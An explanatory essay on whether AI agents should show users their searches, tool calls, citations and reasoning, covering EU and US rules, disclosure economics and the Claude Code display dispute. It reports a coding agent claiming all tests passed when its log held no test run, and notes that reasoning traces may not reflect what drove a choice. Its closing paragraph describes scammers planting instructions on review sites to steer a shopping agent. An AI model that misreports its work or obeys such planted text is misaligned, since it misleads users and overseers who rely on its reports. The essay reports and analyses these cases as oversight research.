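# Should users see an AI agent's searches and tool calls, and will disclosure change behavior?

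## What can an AI agent show of its work?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, open files, run code or operate other programs. People use agents to do research, write software and choose what to buy. An agent may take dozens of steps before its user sees any of the answer. The company behind the agent decides how much of that work users see, which might be every search and page, a one-line summary, or only the finished answer.

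That choice raises the questions of whether users should see the searches an agent ran and the sources it read, and whether anyone would behave differently if companies had to show them. The answers depend on what an agent can show. An agent leaves several records of the same job, which differ in who wrote them and how much a reader can rely on them.

### How an agent works

The model in an AI agent produces text. To search the web, open a file or operate other software, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that a surrounding program reads and carries out. The program adds the result to the text that the model works from, then runs the model again. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, tells programmers who build on its Claude models that the model "never runs anything on its own". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's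 programming agent. The program keeps querying the model until the model stops issuing tool calls and writes a message to the user. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose someone asks an agent for the best vacuum cleaner under $300. This is an ordinary thing to ask. OpenAI, in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), gave a request for the quietest cordless stick vacuum as one of its own examples. The program sends the model the question, a list of available tools and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. The run then goes like this:

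1. The model requests a search for well-reviewed vacuums under $300. The program returns a list of links, and the model opens two review articles.
2. Both reviews put the same vacuum first. The model searches for complaints about it and opens a forum thread written by owners.
3. A third search, for prices, brings up three shops. The model opens the first two shops' pages and skips the third.
4. A fourth search finds the manufacturer's site, and the model opens the page of specifications.
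5. The model issues no more tool calls. It writes an answer recommending the vacuum, at $279 from the first shop.

That makes four searches, six opened pages, one skipped shop and one recommendation.

### Five records of one run

Each page the agent fetched is a retrieval source, whether or not the answer links to it. The table lists the records a person might ask for afterwards.

| Record | What it holds in the vacuum run | Who writes it | How it can mislead with nobody lying |
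|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Ten tool calls and their results. The third shop appears in a list of results, with no request to open its page | The surrounding program | The stored copy may leave out some calls or results |
| Reasoning trace | Text comparing the reviews, perhaps with a reason for passing over the third shop | The model, though a second model often summarizes it | The written reason may differ from whatever drove the choice, and a summary drops detail |
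| Self-report | "I compared reviews and checked prices at the main shops." | The model | One main shop went unchecked |
| Citations | Links to one review, the first shop and the manufacturer | The model, in its answer | A link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it |
| Pages fetched but not cited | The second review, the forum thread and the second shop | Nobody: a reader subtracts the citations from the log | Any gap in the log carries over, and an uncited page may have mattered a lot or not at all |

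The action log is the only one of these that the model does not write, so the model cannot embellish it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) rely on this difference in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a study of 5,851 sessions with coding agents. They treat the agent's stated plan and closing report as narration and check both against the log of tool calls.

The company that keeps the log of an agent's searches can still leave entries out. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in spring 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite what they visited, with a median of two pages visited and two cited. But 7% of the links in their answers led to pages that were not in the search logs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI returned only part of the list, though they say the models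 may have recalled some addresses from training. OpenAI now offers programmers a list that it describes, in *Web search*, as every address the model consulted. The addresses don't show what the model read on each page. OpenAI also limits how much text from search results reaches the model, so a model that "opened six pages" may have read only parts of them.

Agents also make more familiar mistakes when they report their own work. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported that all tests had passed. The log contained searches through the test files but no command that ran the tests. They decline to call this fabrication, since the agent may have "believed" it had reached the state it described. Reports also leave out most actions, and a typical one in their data mentions about one in eleven. Errors are also to be expected in long jobs, because the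 model may no longer have the full history when it writes its closing report. Bolin explains that when a conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. A closing report written after that point is based on the shorter version.

Citations can look sound without supporting the claims attached to them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that almost all their links worked and most led to pages on the right topic. Yet the share of cited claims that passed a fact check ranged from 24% for the weakest model to 77% for the best. Some of these failures may be clerical errors. In the research agents that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) covers, one component plans, several others each write a research note, and a final writer combines the notes. Each note has its own numbered source list, so source 3 in one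 note is a different page from source 3 in the next. If the final writer mixes up the lists, it attaches a real page to the wrong claim.

Pages fetched but not cited are harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues define an "attribution gap" as the number of relevant pages a model visited minus the number it cited. In the vacuum run, the agent visited six relevant pages and cited three, so the gap is three. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models drew on ten pages and cited five. A gap could be harmless, because careful researchers read more than they cite. But the uncited pages could also include the one that decided the answer. If a complaint in the forum thread sent the agent to the manufacturer's specifications, the thread shaped the recommendation even though the answer doesn't link to it.

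Companies disagree on what "citation" means. In *Citations*, xAI uses it for every source its agent encountered, including pages that the agent examined and set aside, and calls the links inside the answer "inline citations". The vacuum run has at least six citations by xAI's definition and three by OpenAI's. A law that ordered companies to "disclose citations" would therefore get very different lists from the two companies. Here "citation" means a source that the answer names as support.

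The log shows that the agent skipped the third shop, but none of the five records shows why. The reason might be mundane. OpenAI, for example, trains its shopping model to avoid low-quality and spammy sites, and asks merchants who want to be sure of appearing to complete an allowlisting process. Or the developer might have written a line into the system prompt favoring shops that pay it a commission, though OpenAI states that its own results are organic. A reasoning trace might answer the question, but only if the model wrote down its real reason and someone outside the company could read the trace.

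### Keeping a log, opening it, showing it

A company decides whether to keep a log of an agent's work, whether to let the user open it, and whether to display it by default. Arguments about transparency in agents tend to treat these three decisions as one. In the vacuum run, the company could store all ten tool calls without letting the user see them, put them behind a "show steps" button, or list each page as the agent opens it.

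Users can object even when a company changes only what an agent shows by default. *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a February 2026 article in The Register, describes a new default view in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The view replaced the names of the files the agent read with a line such as "Read 3 files". Users could still see the names by pressing a key combination, but developers objected because they had used the names to notice at a glance when the agent was looking in the wrong place.

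Businesses that use Anthropic's models receive a record of the model's reasoning that they cannot read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the business passes back with its next request. No setting returns the raw text. A different model writes a readable summary, but with recent Claude models the business receives it only if its programmers request it. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. This practice has already confused people who study stored transcripts. In a Hacker News comment, bcherny, who leads Claude Code, explained that reasoning missing from such files "is still there, and is simply not user-facing".

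The business that builds on the model controls these settings, not the person shopping for a vacuum. OpenAI requires businesses that display its web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links. A business can also request the longer list of everything the model consulted, but it doesn't have to show that list to users. The shopper in the example would see links to the three cited pages, but would see the other three pages only if the business chose to show them.

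### Who would look, and what for

A shopper wants to know whether this one purchase is sound. The three links and a note that the agent never checked the third shop would probably be enough, and few shoppers will read ten tool calls to save $20.

The business deploying the agent has other worries, such as why a run failed or why it cost so much. What it can find out depends on where the agent's loop runs. If the business runs the tools itself, it can record every call because each one passes through its own code. If it uses the web search that Anthropic hosts, the model may search several times on Anthropic's machines before returning a response, and the business knows only what Anthropic includes in that response. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that companies running agents for users should keep activity logs, because they tend to have access to everything that goes in and out.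 Those logs would not cover agents that people run on their own hardware.

An outside auditor can compare runs, which no single user can do. One skipped shop means little, but it would be significant if an agent skipped the same shop in nine runs out of ten and never skipped shops that pay commission. A regulator could go further and require companies to keep their logs in a common form. Strauss and colleagues want developers, corporate buyers and potentially regulators to insist on a standard trace of every retrieval step, so that outsiders could compare what each company's models read with what they cite.

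Each additional person who can read an agent's logs reduces the user's privacy. This matters more when the user has asked about a diagnosis or a divorce than when they have searched for a vacuum. Chan warns that whoever collects such records could use them for surveillance or sell them, and suggests confining the measures to high-stakes areas or recording less detail, such as which tool an agent used but not what it sent or received.

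### Two questions that can have different answers

A display can help the user even if it doesn't change how developers act. Suppose a scrupulous company's agent skipped the third shop by accident. A shopper who can see the omission can check that shop in a minute. In a small study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed completed jobs that contained errors. They understood the jobs better and detected more errors with an editable diagram of the agent's steps than without one.

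Disclosure can also change behavior when no user reads the log. Suppose the developer's system prompt does favor shops that pay commission. Even if no shopper ever opens the log, the developer may delete that line because an auditor or journalist might look. This kind of deterrence can work through very few readers, as when a handful of users noticed xAI's Grok 4 searching for its owner's views. But someone must be able to act on the discovery, and Chan says plainly that information alone does not reduce risk.

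"Behavior" in the second question therefore has to include the model's and the user's as well as the developer's. A trained model may act differently depending on what its training rewarded, and a user may check more carefully, or stop checking because a long list of sources looks reassuring. A disclosure rule, meaning a legal duty to publish or show specified information, may not end bad conduct. The conduct may instead continue in a form or place that the rule does not cover, which is called displacement. The developer in the example could delete the line about commissions and train the model on thousands of sample answers that favor the paying shops. An auditor reading the system prompt would find nothing wrong with it, but the agent would still skip the third shop.

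## What do agents show today, and what does the law require?

Developers must tell a shopper in the EU that the agent recommending her vacuum is an AI, unless that is obvious, but they don't have to tell her that it skipped the third shop. The laws and regulators that do address records of an agent's steps mostly direct those records to businesses and authorities, and the EU has postponed its main rules on them until at least December 2027. For now, developers largely decide what users see, and their choices vary widely.

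### What 30 agents showed at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares in detail 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, which they found with the help of AI research tools. Each agent had to work with some independence, which included making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be prominent, for example by having 10,000 web searches for the product or a developer worth $1 billion. Finally, people had to be able to use it for general tasks without knowing how to program. This last condition excluded GitHub Copilot, which only helps with code, but not Claude Code, which can do other kinds of work through the code it writes.

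The final list has 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent, and five agents that operate a browser or a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are platforms businesses use to build agents that automate office work.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent. Each handled a group of fields across all the agents, so that one person judged each feature, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents, websites and demos, and opened accounts to look at the interfaces where they could, but they did not test what the agents did. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and few sent substantive comments.

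On what users can see, the researchers give three counts:

- Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, with visible reasoning.
- Six show summarized reasoning without detailed traces of their tool calls.
- Twelve provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user reaches a rate limit.

These counts are rough. They add up to 28, and the third covers usage monitoring, which could mean showing how much someone has used the agent rather than what the agent did. The first two combine actions with reasoning, so an agent that listed all ten tool calls in the vacuum run but showed no reasoning would fit neither group, although it would give the shopper most of what she needs.

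A lack of public documentation is also weaker evidence that a feature is missing than a confirmed absence. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only where they confirmed the absence. For many of the business platforms, they could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Some of the twelve may keep good logs that their developers haven't described publicly.

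On a cautious reading, about a third of prominent agents offered a detailed view of their steps. The six that show only summarized reasoning seem to me the most awkward group for anyone who wants to check an agent's work.

Users of those six can read a model's account of the work but have no action log to check it against.

Seeing an agent's steps helps more when the user can still intervene. Five of the 30 agents have a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions live, and 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Users of Comet and Browser Use, another browser agent, have little chance to intervene after sending a request. A shopper who noticed Comet skipping the third shop would probably have to wait for the answer and ask again.

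The websites an agent visits could in principle provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer. The third shop's server records would show whether the agent ever opened its page, but only if the shop could recognize the agent. Often it can't, because only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site can verify, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

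Displays have changed since this snapshot. Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default view drew complaints within weeks of the cutoff, so the counts don't describe displays in late 2026, but they are a baseline for comparison.

### What a programmer can record

Developers who build on AI models can get much more than a list of links. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, November 2026) reports on 36 runs in which two agents, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model, compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The researchers called the models through the companies' programming interfaces and saved all 450 search queries, the sources each search returned, and the sources each report cited. For the OpenAI agent, they also saved which pages it opened and what it searched for within them.

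Those records show that the Anthropic agent had a tool for opening web pages but never used it. It wrote all 18 of its reports from search results. Someone who received only the report and its links might reasonably assume that the agent had opened the linked pages.

A user with the complete list of searches could still have missed the criterion that decided a ranking, which matters for any rule about showing searches. Some prompts emphasized long-term growth and others resilience. On growth, the OpenAI reports that ranked the companies favored Microsoft, based on growth balanced against risk or predictability. The Anthropic ones favored Alphabet, based on how fast each company was growing. Yet the OpenAI agent's searches and sources did not differ detectably between the prompts. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that interfaces could let users see and adjust the criteria. Their study covers one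 task with six runs per prompt for each agent, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### What the EU's AI Act gives to whom

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024 and phased in over several years. It assigns most duties to two kinds of company. A "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an employer that uses an agent to sort job applications. The vacuum shopper is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so she doesn't receive anything the Act grants to deployers.

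The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are listed in two annexes. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices, and neither annex includes shopping advice.

| Who benefits | What they get | Article | Applies from |
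|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone an agent deals with directly | Notice that it is an AI, unless that is obvious | 50(1) | August 2, 2026 |
| Businesses using high-risk systems | Systems that log events, with instructions for using the logs | 12, 13 | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Workers | Notice before an employer uses a high-risk system at work | 26(7) | The same two dates |
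| People subject to Annex III decisions | Notice that a high-risk system is involved | 26(11) | December 2, 2027 |
| People adversely affected by those decisions | An explanation | 86 | August 2, 2026 on paper, though it depends on postponed rules |
| The EU's AI Office | Power to order access to systems and retention of data | 75a | August 2026 |

Suppose an employer uses an agent to research job applicants on the web and rank them. Under *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, the provider must build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database, the input that produced a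 match and the people who verified the result.

No such list exists for the hiring agent. If the agent confused an applicant with a convicted criminal of the same name, the search that caused the mistake would surely be relevant to identifying a risk, but a provider could argue that a routine query is not relevant. Article 12 therefore requires a log but does not settle whether it must include every search and every page.

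The employer must also be able to use what the system records. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Both retention duties cover only logs "under their control", which could matter for searches that run on the model developer's machines.

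The applicant gets less. The employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. If it rejects her, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the terms, which require the employer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer doesn't have to hand over the log, so the applicant has to take its account largely on trust, even if the employer holds a record that could contradict that account.

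### What the 2026 amendment postponed

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Regulation 2026/1744 in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) moved them to the later dates in the table. It postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that follow from them. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, the right to an explanation. But that right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

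Systems already on the market will also be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their designs change significantly after the relevant date. An employer could keep using a hiring agent that its provider launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged, and the Act would not require either company to give anyone a log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Developers revise agents often, so how much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change.

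### What already applies in the EU

Article 50, which requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, has applied since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the vacuum agent emailed the third shop to ask about stock, it should tell the shop's staff both facts.

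The European Commission's guidelines come closest to covering an agent's steps in a passage about the person who gives it instructions. Agents should "disclose themselves" to that person at key steps, such as when they ask for authorization, report back, or rely on the output of another AI system. On the plainer reading, the agent only has to identify itself again at these steps, though a more generous reading would also have it point out that it used another system's output. Under the plainer reading, a developer could comply with a label above the "buy" button that reminds the shopper she is using an AI, without telling her about the six pages the agent opened.

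The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 50 itself is binding, and according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company can be fined for failing to identify its AI or to label certain AI-generated content, but the article does not require it to disclose its agent's searches.

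Regulators can get more access to AI systems than users can. The amendment that delayed the logging rules also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. Under the new Article 75a, the office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. Its officials can also inspect premises and copy records. These powers cover systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT.

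If the AI Office suspected a breach, it could therefore order a company to preserve an agent's logs and let officials examine them, but it could not recover logs the company had never kept. The shopper would not see the logs, because the office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. The office must publish its decisions on violations, with the company's name and any penalty, so she might learn that a company had broken the law without seeing the record of her own purchase.

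### What US financial regulators ask of firms

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain, which makes auditing harder. It suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do and decide, how to monitor which systems they access, and where a person should review their work. For generative AI more broadly, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used.

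A log of prompts and outputs would leave out much of an agent's work. If a broker's agent read eight pages before recommending a stock, the log might record the customer's question and the recommendation but not the pages. FINRA's separate suggestion to track agents' actions would fill that gap, but it is not binding. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert describes agents that execute trades and watch for market manipulation, and adds that the publication creates no new legal requirements.

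Firms still have reasons to keep such records. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping apply whatever technology a firm uses, and a firm that can't reconstruct what its agent did will struggle to show FINRA that it supervised the agent properly. But FINRA does not ask firms in its guidance to show these records to the customers whose money the agent invested.

Several better-known disclosure laws elsewhere are about identifying AI, rather than showing the steps an agent took. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids people to deceive someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025, both visibly and in the file's metadata. US federal law also bans deceptive business practices, so a developer that advertised "we check every major shop" would take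 a legal risk if its agent didn't. But the ban doesn't give customers a general right to see the agent's log.

### The nearest thing to a right of access

Data protection law comes closest to giving users a right to see an agent's searches and tool calls. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK's version of it, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond. Searches an agent ran for a named account holder are arguably personal data, more clearly so when they concern that person's diagnosis or divorce.

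The right is a poor substitute for a "show steps" button. A company could argue that a shopper's request doesn't cover the text of a vacuum review, even if it covers the search that found the review, because the review contains no information about her. It could also object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Even a complete reply might arrive weeks after she had bought the vacuum. The company may also have lawfully deleted the log before she asks, since the same law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

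## Why would a developer hide an agent's steps?

The law mostly lets developers decide what to display, so what the shopper sees depends on what developers gain by showing it. A well-known argument in economics implies that they would show nearly everything without being required to. If buyers treat nondisclosure as a bad sign, good sellers will disclose so that nobody mistakes them for bad ones, and then middling sellers will have to disclose too.

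### The argument that no rule is needed

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can't lie about it, but may be vague. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would make more money by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The argument holds even for a monopolist, who faces no competition from honest sellers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman whose buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavorable to his product.

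Suppose there are many shopping agents whose thoroughness ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Users will pay more for a more thorough agent, but they can't judge thoroughness unless the developer shows them the agent's log.

1. Users start by assuming that a silent agent is average, which means 50. Every developer whose agent scores above 50 gains by showing the log.
2. The silent agents now range from 0 to 50, so users assume 25. Developers with agents above 25 show their logs.
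3. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and the next group gives in. After seven rounds only agents that score below 1 are still silent.

Economists call this process unraveling. It hasn't fully happened with AI agents, since only ten of the 30 in the 2025 AI Agent Index showed detailed traces of their actions. If it had, hiding an agent's searches would amount to admitting that they were very poor, and the only legal rule needed would be a ban on lying. At least one of the argument's assumptions must therefore be wrong here.

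### Why it breaks down for agents

Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that showing the log costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points of quality. The developer of an agent that scores *t* is then indifferent between showing and hiding the log when *t* − 10 equals *t*/2, the average score of the agents whose logs are hidden. That gives *t* = 20, so developers hide the logs of all agents that score below 20. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 30 points, developers hide the logs of all agents that score below 60, which is more than half the market.

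He also assumes that buyers notice when a log is missing and draw the right conclusion. Suppose showing the log is free, but half the users ignore its absence and assume the agent is average. The other half reason correctly, and developers earn the average of what the two groups would pay. The borderline is now where *t* = ½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/2, or about 33. If showing the log also costs 10, the borderline rises to about 47. The numbers are only illustrative, but these two fairly modest changes are enough to make almost half the developers hide their logs.

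There is experimental evidence that people misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders had a fairly accurate idea of how receivers would guess, and those who expected receivers to be gullible withheld more.

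The players who misread silence hadn't received repeated feedback on their guesses. I think this is the most important detail for agents, because a shopper gets hardly any feedback. If the third shop had the same vacuum for $249, she will probably never find out. She may not even know there was a third shop, whereas everyone in the experiment knew that a number existed and that the other player had chosen not to report it.

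Claims about agents are also hard to check. Grossman's argument covers facts that an outsider can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", and "We search the web thoroughly" is similar. A log is more specific, but the shopper has no independent copy to compare it with. For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty on something the buyer can observe. For example, a carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay for breakdowns. The developer of a shopping agent could refund the difference if the shopper finds the vacuum cheaper at a major shop within a month. A refund might help her more than seeing ten tool calls, though it is hard to imagine an equivalent for research on a diagnosis.

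Users who distrust a developer for hiding its agent's steps could be misjudging it, since the best sellers sometimes disclose nothing. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them. Somewhat weaker competitors disclosed to stand out from the worst. Similarly, a famous AI company could hide its agent's steps and rely on its reputation, while a newcomer shows every search.

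Penalizing companies for silence could make them disclose less, depending on who receives the money. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if he is caught withholding his estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increase. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes without an estimate. A fine paid to the state would not have this effect. An article on VoxEU favors a gentler remedy, which is to help customers "understand the sound of silence". For the vacuum agent, that could be a line saying "1 shop found but not checked".

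### Clutter, and the case of Claude Code

Developers also have their own reasons for showing less. Anthropic said it wanted to reduce clutter when version 2.1.20 of Claude Code introduced the "Read 3 files" display in early 2026, which drew complaints from developers who use the tool.

*Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026), an article published by the software company Tessl, describes how earlier versions of Claude Code printed a line for each file, with its name and the number of lines read. The new version hid these details and replaced the agent's search patterns with a count of searches. Programmers would not have learned this from Anthropic's (2026) release notes for January 27, around the time of the change. The notes explain that "collapsed read/search groups" will use the present tense during the work and the past tense afterwards, but don't mention file names.

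After complaints spread, bcherny explained the decision on Hacker News. He wrote that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now, he said, it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and produced far more output than fits comfortably in a terminal, the text window where programmers use it. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, although he gave no figures. Cat Wu, the product's head, described the same shift in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison. With the first version, she read every permission request closely and often refused.

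The programmers who objected mostly wanted to see less than Anthropic assumed. One chief technology officer explained that files containing the word "payment" could belong to different parts of a large business. He wanted to see in the first three seconds that Claude was looking in the right part, then move on to other work. Another user had often stopped the agent when the file names showed that it lacked context, and saved money by supplying that context. A blind programmer pointed out that a screen reader either reads text aloud or doesn't, so nobody can use one to glance at a collapsed line.

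Several people also asked what they were supposed to do with the number of files. bcherny answered that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything, and might hide more as models improved. This doesn't really explain why the display shows a count instead of names. Three file names take up little more room than "Read 3 files", so the clutter argument is weak for a short list. The argument is much stronger for a job with 400 tool calls, but a display could name the first few files and count the rest.

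Anthropic restored the information in stages:

- It changed the existing "verbose" setting so that it showed file names and search patterns, and moved the bulkier details that verbose mode used to show behind a keyboard shortcut. bcherny later agreed that the company should have renamed the setting, since people kept rejecting it on the basis of what it used to do.
- On February 17, according to Anthropic's release notes, the default view began to show the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent was working.

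Programmers can therefore watch the names go by, but by default no list of them stays on screen. The verbose setting still exists, and according to Anthropic's settings guide, users have been able to turn it on with a single command since version 2.1.181. *Compact Mode Design*, a comparison by Qwen Code's developers, lists Claude Code as compact by default and their own rival programming agent as verbose.

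Throughout the dispute, the full record of tool calls remained in files on users' computers. Sawers describes a free program, claude-devtools, that one annoyed developer built to read those files and display every file read, edit and search. Anthropic had therefore changed only the default display. Fear of copying can't explain why it was shortened to "Read 3 files", because anyone who wanted to copy the full list could open those files.

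### Reasoning traces and distillation

Companies guard reasoning traces much more closely than lists of files, in large part because competitors could use the traces for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A written-out solution is more useful for this than a bare answer because it gives the weaker model steps to imitate on other questions. The trace can help even if it doesn't reflect what drove the stronger model's answer.

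OpenAI has never shown users the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. Its September 2024 announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, lists competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning among the reasons. OpenAI hoped to read the raw text for signs that a model was, say, trying to manipulate someone. Training the model to make the text presentable might defeat this monitoring, so OpenAI preferred to leave the text alone and not show it to customers. This is a reasonable safety argument for hiding raw reasoning, and it would hold even if OpenAI had no competitors.

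Google and Anthropic started out more open. Google let developers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning until May 2025, then replaced it with summaries, which it said were easier to understand and debug. Some developers complained that they could no longer tell where the model had gone wrong. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in February 2025, and began summarizing long traces when it released Claude 4 three months later. At that time, customers who needed the raw text could ask Anthropic's sales staff for access. No setting returns it now.

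In February 2026 Claude Code stopped showing even the summaries by default. bcherny said that most people didn't look at them and that skipping them made the product faster. Other commenters suspected that Anthropic wanted to prevent distillation. That may explain why it withholds the raw text, but bcherny didn't give it as a reason for hiding the summaries. brewpirate's *UI & Display*, an unofficial guide to the settings, lists the summaries as off by default. In May, developers at workshops in London complained to Bloomberg about the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026).

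Developers have some reason to fear distillation. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is also common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's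 terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Hiding the raw traces hasn't stopped distillation. Anthropic was already summarizing Claude's long traces when it made its accusation, and it said that some of the prompts had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Copiers can train on these reconstructions, or on the answers alone. So hiding the traces probably only makes distillation slower and more expensive. That might be enough to justify it commercially, but users lose a way to spot mistakes. One programmer on Hacker News often read the reasoning and noticed an instruction missing from the prompt, and others used it to catch the model making a wrong assumption.

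### Does the same reason cover searches and pages?

A reasoning trace might contain thousands of words of worked solution. The vacuum agent's list has only four searches and six addresses, and a competitor who obtained it would learn little they couldn't guess.

The case for secrecy is stronger when someone can collect such lists in bulk. Anthropic said the distillers wanted Claude's skill at using tools as well as its reasoning and coding. A hundred thousand complete logs, with every query, result and next step, would be good material for teaching another model how to search. They would also reveal something about the program around the model, which companies treat as valuable in itself. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) mentions that Anthropic sent a takedown notice after outside developers reverse-engineered Claude Code. Some short sellers, who bet that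 a share price will fall, similarly avoid disclosure rules so that others can't copy their strategies.

But hiding the list from the shopper does little to stop a distiller, who can sign up as a programmer. If his own software runs the tools, it has to receive every tool call to carry it out. When searches run on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI sells programmers access to the list of addresses the model consulted, though it withholds the raw reasoning. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's tool calls readable on the user's disk. Both companies seem willing to let customers have the list while keeping the reasoning secret.

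Distillation is therefore a fair reason to withhold raw reasoning, and perhaps to limit bulk downloads of complete logs, but a poor reason to hide from a user the searches and pages behind a single answer.

### Security and other people's privacy

Showing which pages an agent opens could help an attacker. If a scammer learns that a shopping agent always opens the same two review sites, he can post text there telling the agent to recommend his shop. He could learn this without anyone else's log, though, by asking the agent to recommend a vacuum. The risk is greater for internal systems, where a log might contain passwords or the names of confidential files and a user might be sharing her screen.

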